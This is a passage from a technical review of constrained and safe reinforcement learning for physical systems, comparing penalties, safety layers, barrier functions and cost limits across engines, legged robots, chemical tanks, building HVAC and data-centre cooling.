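Bedei and colleagues then asked the trained agent to get half of its fuel energy from ethanol. This required settings that the measurement program had not covered, so they switched the monitor off. They relied instead on the penalty for pressure rise, reduced the exploration noise by 40% and let the policy change only slowly.

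| | Before | After 60,000 cycles | After 120,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical deviation from ethanol target (percentage points) | 35.0 | 21.2 | 4.2 |
| Cycles over the pressure limit | 159 | 64 | 4 |
| Load error (bar) | 0.139 | 0.224 | 0.237 |
| Efficiency | 30.4% | 30.9% | 32.6% |

The engine ran for more than two and a half hours without the monitor, and violations became rarer, but this came with a 70% larger load error. The drop may also look larger than it is, because the starting policy broke the limit 159 times here but only 19 times in the earlier validation, and Bedei and colleagues don't explain the difference. Still, a penalty was enough to guide an agent that already behaved safely, which is much easier than guiding an untrained one.

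### Safety layers and barrier filters

The idea of correcting actions before they reach a machine is older. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a *safety layer* to the policy. They trained a small neural network to predict how each part of an action changes a measured quantity over one step:

$$\text{next value} \approx \text{current value} + g^\top a,$$

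where a is the action and g, which depends on the state, holds the effect of each part of it. If the prediction is over the limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back.

Suppose an engine is at 108 °C with a limit of 110 °C. Each unit of extra throttle adds 4 °C by the next step, and each unit of extra coolant flow removes 3 °C. The agent proposes one unit of throttle and no coolant, for a predicted 112 °C. The safety layer changes this to 0.68 units of throttle and 0.24 of coolant, which gives exactly 110 °C. A monitor like the one on the combustion engine would scale the action back toward a safe starting point, here no change to either setting, and stop at 0.5 units of throttle and no coolant. The safety layer keeps more of the throttle because it can add coolant to offset the heat. But it depends on a linear prediction, while the engine monitor needs only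 a record of which settings caused trouble.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within walls. The layer prevented every violation in ten training runs per task. For comparison, they penalised the agent for being near the walls and tried six widths for the penalised zone. The agent still committed many violations at every width, and on the spaceship tasks it learned worse with the penalty than without one. They point out that, whatever the size of the penalty, an agent has to break a constraint often enough for the bad outcome to affect its value estimates.

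The count of zero excludes the preparation, in which Dalal and colleagues trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes ended when the agent broke a limit. On a real machine, they expect a cautious backup controller to take over at that point. They also assume that the agent can correct a problem within one or a few steps, with some margin for inertia. An engine that heats slowly would need a wide margin.

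A *control barrier function* is a more formal way to build such a margin. It restricts how fast a system may approach its limit, and the restriction tightens as the limit gets closer. In *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023) used barrier functions to filter a cruise controller's actions, so that the controller could explore freely without collisions. In *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026) applied one to a car's heat pump on a test bench. The agent's reward contained only efficiency and cabin-air comfort. The barrier function kept the pressure and temperature after the compressor below their limits by restricting how far each new trial setting could move. The method came within 2% of the best possible efficiency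 and cut calibration time by 69% compared with the conventional approach.

### A walking robot whose motors overheat

This kind of correction doesn't always work for a legged robot. Cutting a motor's torque keeps it cool, but the robot may need that torque to stay upright. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) say this is why methods for robot arms, which limit torque or power, don't transfer easily to walking robots. They wanted the agent to find a gait that produces less heat.

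Their robot, a Unitree A1, has three motors in each leg. For a single motor with temperature T, the thermal model is

$$C\,\dot T = I^2 R_d - \frac{T - T_E}{R},$$

where $\dot T$ is the rate of temperature change, C the heat capacity, I the current, $R_d$ the electrical resistance of the windings, $T_E$ the temperature of the surroundings and R the resistance to heat flow. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat from the windings. The motors sit close together and warm each other, so the full model links all twelve of them to their neighbours, the onboard computer and the air.

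Training took place in a simulator that included this model, in episodes of 20 seconds. Motor temperatures hardly change in that time, so a penalty on temperature itself would depend mostly on how hot the motors were at the start. Qian and colleagues used a barrier condition on the rate of change instead:

$$\dot T \le 0.35\,(60 - T).$$

The barrier condition requires a motor at its limit of 60 °C to stop warming and a hotter one to cool down. If the condition always held, the gap to the limit could shrink no faster than exponentially, so a motor that started below 60 °C would never cross it. In Garg and colleagues' heat pump, a barrier function restricts which settings the agent can try. In the robot, the condition is part of the reward, and breaking it only lowers that reward. The agent can therefore accept a little overheating to avoid a fall, but there is no guarantee that the motors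 stay below 60 °C.

Qian and colleagues also clip the temperature on the right-hand side to between 55 and 65 °C:

| Motor temperature | Clipped temperature | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 55 °C | at most +1.75 |
| 55 °C | 55 °C | at most +1.75 |
| 58 °C | 58 °C | at most +0.7 |
| 60 °C | 60 °C | 0 or falling |
| 62 °C | 62 °C | falling by at least 0.7 |
| 70 °C | 65 °C | falling by at least 1.75 |

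They don't state the unit of time, but it is probably a minute. They chose the factor of 0.35 so that a hot motor could meet the condition by switching off, and no such motor cools by 1.75 °C per second. The upper clip keeps the condition from requiring faster cooling than is physically possible. The lower clip reduces the influence of the starting temperature.

### Results in simulation and on the robot

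Qian and colleagues analysed the new gait in simulation, with a 4 kg load on one side of the robot. The robot stood taller, pitched its body more and took quicker steps than it did under a policy trained without the heat penalty. The same joint torque produced more upward force, so the legs could carry the robot with less torque.

The real robot carried 3 kg on its back and walked at 1 m/s on flat ground. With the policy trained without the heat penalty, it stopped after about seven minutes when the front-left knee motor overheated. With the thermal policy, it walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. The tests took place outdoors, so the motors didn't start at the same temperatures, but this is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference.

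The thermal policy also walked cautiously when the motors were cool, which Qian and colleagues say limits the robot on steep slopes and stairs. The lower clip probably contributes to this. If the time unit is a minute, a motor at 30 °C can warm by only 1.75 °C per minute without a penalty, although it could safely warm much faster. A gait that heats a motor from 30 to 60 °C in seven minutes averages more than 4 °C per minute, so the agent would get a penalty from the first minute.

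Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, attribute the caution to using one network for two styles of walking. They first trained a policy that ignored heat, then froze it and trained a second policy to correct it. One penalty discourages all corrections, and another discourages heating the motors, mainly those already hot, so the second policy should do little while the robot is cool. Carrying 3 kg over mixed terrain, the robot walked for over 13 minutes with both policies, compared with about five with the first alone.

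### Penalising the temperature a gait leads to

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, object to penalising the rate of warming because the penalty then depends on a motor's starting temperature as well as the gait. The same gait warms a cold motor quickly but barely warms a hot motor near its final temperature. They instead penalise the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. In their model, adding 10 watts of heat to a motor raises its temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds but raises its predicted final temperature by about 20 degrees, so the agent gets a clear signal within one gait cycle.

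The prediction needs only the average squared torque and joint speed, and the program solves a set of 13 linear equations at every step. Ségas and colleagues fitted the thermal model to two runs of one robot, a Unitree Go2. On twelve later test runs, including some with a second robot, the model's typical error was just under 1 °C.

The penalty concentrates on the hottest motors, because one overheated motor is enough to stop the robot. It converts each predicted temperature to a score x, which is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C, and combines the twelve scores as

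$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i^{20}\Big)^{1/20}.$$

If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 40 °C, the result is 0.88. If all twelve are heading for 60 °C, it is 0.5, and this lower value favours spreading the load. A plain average would give 0.08 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which would favour the gait that burns out one motor.

A faster robot gets more cooling air, so the policy could have lowered its predicted temperature by moving faster than commanded. To prevent this, the researchers used the commanded speed in the prediction instead of the actual speed.

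| Study | Load and ground | Ordinary policy | Thermal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 3 kg, flat | about 7 min | over 26 min |
| Wan and colleagues | 3 kg, mixed | about 5 min | over 13 min |
| Ségas and colleagues | 5 kg, flat | 19 min | 174 min |

The 174-minute walk in the last row ended when the battery ran out, with the hottest motor still 14 °C below its shutdown temperature of about 86 °C. The room was also warmer than in the 19-minute test. The three studies used two robots with different temperature limits, so the times in different rows don't show which method is best.

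Ségas and colleagues' policy has no temperature input, so it can't walk more carefully when a motor is already hot, whereas Qian and colleagues' policy can because it receives the measured temperatures. For a long patrol at a steady pace, a gait that never overheats the motors is enough. A robot that has to sprint up a staircase with warm motors might need the temperature readings.

### Robots trained through terminations or constraints alone

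Other researchers have taken limits out of the reward altogether. Constraints as Terminations, a 2024 method for legged robots by Elliot Chane-Sane and colleagues, treats a broken constraint as the end of an episode, much as the motor simulation does with its limit on electric current.

Terminations work well for joint-limit violations and collisions, which follow quickly from an action, but less well for overheating. In a 20-second episode, a motor that starts at 40 °C won't reach 60 °C however badly the robot walks, while one that starts at 62 °C is over the limit before the agent has done anything. In both cases, the agent learns almost nothing about its gait from whether the episode terminates.

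Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, set the reward to zero and described the whole task with constraints. Each constraint has its own multiplier λ and a function g whose expected discounted total must be at least zero. The agent maximises the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its λ. To keep an engine hot at most 10% of the time, g would be −0.9 for each hot step and 0.1 for each cool one, so the total is zero when the engine is hot for exactly 10% of discounted time.

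The researchers trained Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, to stand up from random positions. The constraints covered its final pose, falling, body contact with the floor, the speed of its hip joints and its final tilt. In simulation, the robot reached the target pose when trained with these constraints, but not when trained with five hand-written rewards. Without further training, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses the researchers tried.

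The constraints didn't hold perfectly, however. The limit on body contact was zero, but the simulated robot's body touched the floor 0.6% of the time. Adding the contact constraint had cut the rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the later constraints on speed and tilt raised it again. Ishihara and colleagues also concede that five failed rewards don't prove that no reward would work.

Constraints as Terminations failed to learn the same task. This is weak evidence against the method, which was designed for robots that also receive a reward. Here the reward was zero and most of the constraints applied only at the last step, so the agent lost no reward when an episode ended early.

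An approach based only on constraints requires the engineer to define "good enough". For the small engine problem, the engineer would have to require, say, 1.3 units of work per step, and the agent would gain nothing by reaching 1.4. Ishihara and colleagues accept that goals such as walking as fast as possible still need a reward. Their approach suits heat better, at least if the constraint applies to Ségas and colleagues' predicted final temperature. An engineer could then require a final temperature below 75 °C instead of tuning a penalty weight until the motors stay below that limit.

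### Reversed signs in the published formulas

Four of these papers contain a formula that, as printed, does the opposite of what the text describes:

| Study | Formula as printed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bedei and colleagues | Subtracts the allowed size of an action from its actual size, then keeps only negative values | Penalises safe actions and ignores unsafe ones |
| Qian and colleagues | Adds the rate of warming where the barrier condition subtracts it | No positive factor could replace 0.35 |
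| Wan and colleagues | Uses a minimum where the description requires a maximum | Cool motors count fully instead of hardly at all |
| Ishihara and colleagues | Maximises over the multipliers instead of minimising | Raises the weight of constraints that already hold |

The trained agents behaved as the researchers intended, so the programs were probably correct. Ishihara and colleagues' pseudocode, for example, changes the multipliers in the right direction. But an engineer who copied the engine formula as printed would train an agent to leave the safe area. The engineer can catch this before training by putting one safe and one dangerous action through the reward function and checking that the dangerous one scores lower.

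### Protection during and after learning

On the combustion engine, the agent needed measured limits and a monitor that could overrule it before it started learning, because its early actions were mostly unsafe and the engine was real. The penalties trained the agent to propose actions that the monitor didn't have to change. Without them, it could have kept relying on the monitor, and switching the monitor off for the ethanol test would have been reckless. After training, the agent could adapt under penalties alone, but only in small steps and with some violations. For everyday use, there is little reason to remove the monitor, since it already exists and also covers late computations.

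The walking robot learned in simulation, where a motor can't burn out, so it needed no monitor during training. It did need an accurate thermal model and a penalty that responded within seconds to damage that takes minutes to build up. After training, the real robot used the learned gait without the penalty, so it still depended on its built-in overheat protection whenever the load, the weather or the motor's wear differed from the simulation. That protection saves the motor, but the robot may fall if it cuts the power on a staircase.

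## Cooling plants, heated buildings and chemical tanks

The operator of a cooling plant already has most of the objective in writing, unlike the designer of a walking robot, who has to invent a reward for walking well. The electricity bill gives the price of energy, and the building or equipment comes with a temperature range. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, where the reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in each five-minute step. The temperature range is harder to include because dollars of electricity and degrees of discomfort have no common unit.

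### A chemical tank with a limit on risk

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use the example of a chemical plant that can explode. The plant's yield is a natural reward, but they think the cost of an explosion shouldn't be put into the same number, for example when lives are at stake. They also object that an engineer can't tell from a large penalty how likely a failure is.

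They therefore keep risk as a second signal. It is 1 when the plant enters an error state, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. An episode can contain at most one such 1, so the expected undiscounted total is the probability of ever failing, and the agent can learn it in the same way as any other return. The agent then maximises

$$\xi \times \text{value} - \text{risk},$$

where value is the expected return and ξ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts. It

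1. starts with ξ = 0, so that the agent looks for the policy with the lowest risk,
2. raises ξ slightly and continues training from the existing estimates, and
3. repeats this until the risk passes the limit.

If both signals have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. The procedure therefore starts with an infinite penalty and lowers it, whereas the usual multiplier starts at zero and rises after the agent breaks the limit.

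Geibel and Wysotzki call their method heuristic, and it considers only policies that never randomise. On the small engine with a 10% limit on hot time, it would therefore select the policy that always eases, which uses none of the allowed hot time.

The main test was a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best when the outflow from the tank is 0.8, so the reward is minus the squared deviation from 0.8. The inflow varies randomly, and the tank level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps. An agent that ignored risk would hold the outflow at 0.8 throughout. With average inflows, the level would then peak at 0.74, so a slightly larger inflow than usual would push it past the 0.75 limit.

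The table compares the total squared deviation (lower is better) with that of an earlier optimisation method by Pu Li and others (2002), which assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows.

| Method | Information used during the run | 20% risk allowed | 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier optimisation method | Time | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned policy | Time and past actions | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
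| Learned policy | Time and tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The agent that could read the tank level did best by a wide margin. But the earlier method fixes all 16 outflows in advance, and when the agent had to do the same, it did better than that method at 20% risk and worse at 10%. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from measuring the level. A fairer comparison would use a version of the earlier method that recalculates its schedule at every step from the measured level. Geibel and Wysotzki mention this option but don't test it.

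In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits, and the lowest risk the agent achieved was 6.2%. An engineer who had set a limit of 5% would have seen in the first stage, while ξ was still zero, that the agent was not meeting that limit. Geibel and Wysotzki expect that giving the agent more measurements, such as the inflow rates, would lower the risk.

### Turning power use into a reward

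In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) built a simulator of a plant that cools a large building with chilled water. The agent can control the number of chillers and pumps, the water temperatures and the flow rates. Breaking a hard limit, such as the permitted range for the chilled water, ends the episode. Soft limits add terms to the reward. The agent also observes every violation.

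For the power use W, they wanted a reward that falls as power rises, equals 1 at zero power and changes noticeably over the plant's working range. They chose

$$r = \frac{1}{W/\alpha + 1},$$

where α is a scaling constant that depends on the plant. For industrial chillers they suggest about 1,000 kW.

| Power | Reward with α = 1 kW | Reward with α = 1,000 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 0.091 | 0.990 |
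| 100 kW | 0.010 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 kW | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 3,000 kW | 0.0003 | 0.250 |

With α = 1, W/α is much larger than 1 even at 10 kW, so the reward is close to zero across the whole range. Cutting power from 1,000 to 900 kW raises it by only 0.0001, compared with 0.026 when α = 1,000. An error of 0.01 in the critic's estimates would hide the first improvement but not necessarily the second.

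Poor scaling can also undermine the hard limits. Suppose that running the plant properly takes 1,000 kW, and that an agent can switch off the chillers and use 10 kW for one step before the water gets too warm and the episode ends. If the agent still receives the reward for that last step, it gets 0.09 with α = 1. Running the plant properly for ten steps, the episode length in the experiments, would give it a total of only 0.01, so it would do better by breaking the limit. With α = 1,000, it would get 5 for running the plant properly and 0.99 for breaking the limit.

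Even with a good scale, this conversion can rank policies differently than a simple change of sign would. A plant that runs steadily at 1,000 kW earns 0.5 per step. One that alternates between 100 and 2,000 kW earns 0.62 on average, although it uses 5% more energy. The curve is steeper at low power, so the reward gained at 100 kW outweighs the reward lost at 2,000 kW. An engineer who pays for total energy could use 1 − W/3,000 instead, which also stays between 0 and 1 over this range and, in episodes of fixed length, ranks policies by the energy they use.

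Chervonyi and colleagues tried three learning algorithms and ran each one three times. In the hardest task, choosing no chillers or all three ended the episode, and the water temperature also had to stay in range. Only one algorithm, DMPO, found the best policy. Each episode covered 50 simulated minutes, which is too short to reveal overheating that builds up over hours. The researchers had not yet applied the trained agents to a real plant.

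### An office with a variable electricity price

*Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies* (Sanchez and Cai, 2025) compares using penalties with using a limit in a simulated office of about 100 square metres. Electricity cost 22.2 cents per kilowatt-hour from noon to 6 p.m. and 7.7 cents at other times. The temperature had to stay between 21.5 and 23.5 °C during working hours and between 20.5 and 24.5 °C at night. A controller can save money by cooling the building before noon, so that the floor and walls keep the room comfortable during the expensive hours.

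The baseline was a form of *model predictive control*. This kind of controller uses a model of the building to calculate the best permitted actions for a period ahead, carries out the first one and then recalculates. The baseline minimised energy use one step at a time, while a second version minimised the electricity bill over the next 24 hours.

In the table, one unit of violation is one degree outside the range for one 15-minute step. PPO used a fixed penalty for discomfort, while constrained policy optimization (CPO) used a separate cost critic and a cost limit.

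| Controller | Saving on the bill | Violations | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive, minimises energy | baseline | none | 184 |
| Predictive, minimises the bill | 22.5% | none | 193 |
| PPO, penalty factor 0.01 | 26.2% | 155 | 185 |
| PPO, penalty factor 1 | 9.0% | 5.5 | 205 |
| PPO, penalty factor 10 | 8.4% | 0.36 | 217 |
| CPO, neural networks | 12.3% | 4.2 | 220 |
| CPO, linear functions | 16.1% | 1.3 | 240 |

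With the smallest penalty, PPO had a lower bill than the best predictive controller, but only because it let the temperature leave the comfort range. Its 155 units of violation are equivalent to being one degree outside that range for 39 hours in a month, compared with about 20 minutes for the linear version of CPO. Sanchez and Cai also tried ten penalty factors between 0.1 and 1. Factors up to 0.4 gave lower bills than CPO with neural networks, but each caused at least 30 units of violation.

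The best result, a 16.1% saving, came from CPO with linear functions, while the penalty learners all used neural networks, so they differed in both method and type of function. When both methods used neural networks, CPO had a smaller advantage. It saved 12.3% with 4.2 units of violation, compared with 9.0% and 5.5 for PPO with a factor of 1. Testing a linear learner with a penalty would have shown how much of the remaining gain came from the limit. The learner with the strictest penalty had fewer violations than either version of CPO but saved less.

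The linear version of CPO lowered the bill but used 30% more electricity than the baseline, because it cooled the building heavily while power was cheap. The predictive controller that minimised the bill saved more money and used only 5% more electricity than the baseline. The agent was rewarded for lowering the bill, so an owner who wanted to reduce energy use would have to include it in the reward or set a limit on it.

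When Sanchez and Cai set the limit to zero, training became unstable because the learner used its updates to reduce violations and stopped lowering the bill. Even a limit as small as 0.1 gave results comparable to those of their main experiment.

### Heat pumps and a log barrier

Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, simulated a year of heating in two buildings based on real ones. Building 1 is old and poorly insulated, and Building 2 is newer. The controller set the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump and had to keep the room at 20 °C. A result was acceptable if the average deviation stayed below 0.05 °C and the largest below 2.5 °C. They compared this controller with a simple rule and a predictive controller that used the simulator's own equations.

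Their preferred method, CSAC-LB, puts a *log barrier* on the estimated future cost. An ordinary log barrier is a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches its limit and is undefined beyond it. That causes trouble in reinforcement learning, because an untrained policy often starts on the wrong side. The smoothed version continues as a straight line:

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\mu}\ln(-x) & \text{if } x \le -\frac{1}{\mu^2} \\[4pt] \mu x - \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\mu^2} + \frac{1}{\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

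The factor μ controls how steeply the penalty rises. The learner uses x = max(0, C − d) − 1, where C is the estimated cost and d is the limit, so there is no penalty until the estimate passes the limit. With μ = 10, the value used in the experiments, an excess of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.07, an excess of 2 adds 10.6 and an excess of 3 adds 20.6. The penalty resembles the one on excess hot time in the small engine problem, except that here a cost critic estimates the excess.

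The table shows yearly electricity use in kilowatt-hours, averaged over three runs. Bold figures mark controllers that met both temperature requirements. "Noise" means random errors in what the controller observed.

| Controller | Building 1 | Building 1, noise | Building 2 | Building 2, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 2 | **3,803** | **4,017** | **1,433** | **1,569** |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | **4,729** | **5,542** | **1,897** | **2,588** |
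| Multiplier | 3,452 | 3,584 | 852 | 797 |
| CPO | **19,724** | **24,269** | **30,900** | **27,564** |
| Log barrier | **3,652** | 3,608 | 1,178 | **1,312** |
| Predictive control | **3,451** | **4,450** | 1,186 | 1,819 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the log barrier balances comfort and energy best, but it failed to meet their own requirements in two of four cases, with average deviations of 0.06 and 0.07 °C. The fixed penalty of 2 met both requirements in every case and used 4% to 22% more electricity than the log barrier. An engineer who treats the requirements as binding would choose the penalty in the two cases where the log barrier failed.

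The log barrier's small violations may come from the limit it was given. The researchers set this limit to a total cost of 10, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the cost was the deviation in degrees, a total of 10 would allow an average of 0.1 °C, twice the requirement. The barrier also rises slowly just beyond the limit and becomes steep only once the excess is close to 1. A lower limit might have solved the problem while using a little more electricity.

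With the multiplier, the largest deviation reached between 3.5 and 5.7 °C. CPO kept the rooms warm enough but used at least five times as much electricity as the log barrier, although it had done well in the simulated office. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Setting a separate limit therefore does not guarantee a good controller.

### Simulated and operating data centres

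Experimenting is riskier in a data centre than in a home, because overheated servers can shut down and interrupt the services they run. In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first trained an agent with a penalty in a simulated server hall. After 50 days of learning, it used 20–25% less total power than a conventional controller. During training, however, the hall exceeded its 32 °C limit, in some cases in 1,000 or more of the 4,800 control periods, and sometimes by more than 15 °C.

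Their remedy has two stages. The agent first learns to imitate the existing controller from its records. This prevented violations for three days, but they began once the agent explored alternatives. The second stage therefore predicts the result of each action and, if the hall would get too hot, makes the smallest correction that prevents it. The simplest version of the prediction is

$$\text{hall temperature} = \text{supply air temperature} + \frac{k \times \text{server power}}{\text{airflow}},$$

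where k is a constant that the program fits to the records.

The relation between airflow and temperature is curved, which matters for the kind of safety layer that Dalal and colleagues used. Suppose the supply air is at 20 °C and the servers warm it by 10 °C. Halving the airflow would double the rise and bring the hall to 40 °C, but a straight-line prediction from the current setting gives 35 °C. Doubling the airflow would bring the hall to 25 °C, but the straight line gives 20 °C. The prediction is too low in both cases, so the safety layer could allow a setting that overheats the hall.

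The physical formula also needs less data. A neural network predicted temperatures poorly unless its training data included unsafe conditions, while the physical models could learn from safe records alone. In simulation, the complete method cut violations by 94.5–99% compared with the penalty and total power use by 22.7–26.6% compared with conventional control. The method assumes that the whole hall has one temperature. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a later approach that measures compliance at each server rack instead, so that it can detect a hot rack even when the average temperature is low.

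There is less evidence from operating data centres. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21%, which Zhan and others reported in 2025 from a production data centre. Their agent learned offline from existing data, which avoids trial and error on running servers. An energy figure alone doesn't show how often the temperature left its range, or whether a penalty or a limit kept it within that range.

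The best-known figure is Google's 2016 claim of a 40% reduction in cooling energy. Chervonyi and colleagues list it as an achievement of reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as one without a public primary source that confirms the type of controller. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility.

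Heating and cooling trials in ordinary buildings can also overstate savings, according to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026). This could happen if a trial room draws cooling from neighbouring rooms, whose extra energy use doesn't appear in the trial's results.

### When model predictive control does as well

A predictive controller can handle a temperature range directly by rejecting any plan it predicts will leave the range. With an accurate model and no noise, it gave the best result within the requirements in two cases out of three. In the simulated office, it saved 22.5% with no violations, while the best learner averaged 16.1%. In Building 1 without noise, it used 6% less electricity than the log barrier, and both met the requirements. The controller's model in these tests was identical to the simulated building, so Sanchez and Cai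 treat its result as a theoretical upper bound.

Noise removed that advantage in the heat pump study. In Building 1, the predictive controller's electricity use rose by 29%, while the log barrier's fell by 1%. In Building 2, they rose by 53% and 11%. The predictive controller received the noisy room temperature directly. Engineers often filter such readings first, so the test may exaggerate the controller's sensitivity to noise.

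The predictive controller failed in Building 2 for a different reason, since its largest deviation there was 3.5 °C even without noise. Zhang and colleagues had let it leave the temperature range in exchange for a penalty, with the same weight of 0.1 for both buildings, and they suspect that it needed more tuning. So the predictive controller also relied on a fixed penalty, whose weight worked in only one of the two buildings.

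Sanchez and Cai estimated the parameters of their office model from two weeks of measurements, whereas their learning agent needed more than ten months of data to reach a reasonable policy. This difference complicates the usual argument for learning, which they also make, that a good building model takes a lot of engineering work. For a single office that someone has already modelled, predictive control is the better choice. Learning becomes more attractive if an agent trained on one building needs little further data in the next, which Sanchez and Cai leave to future work to test.
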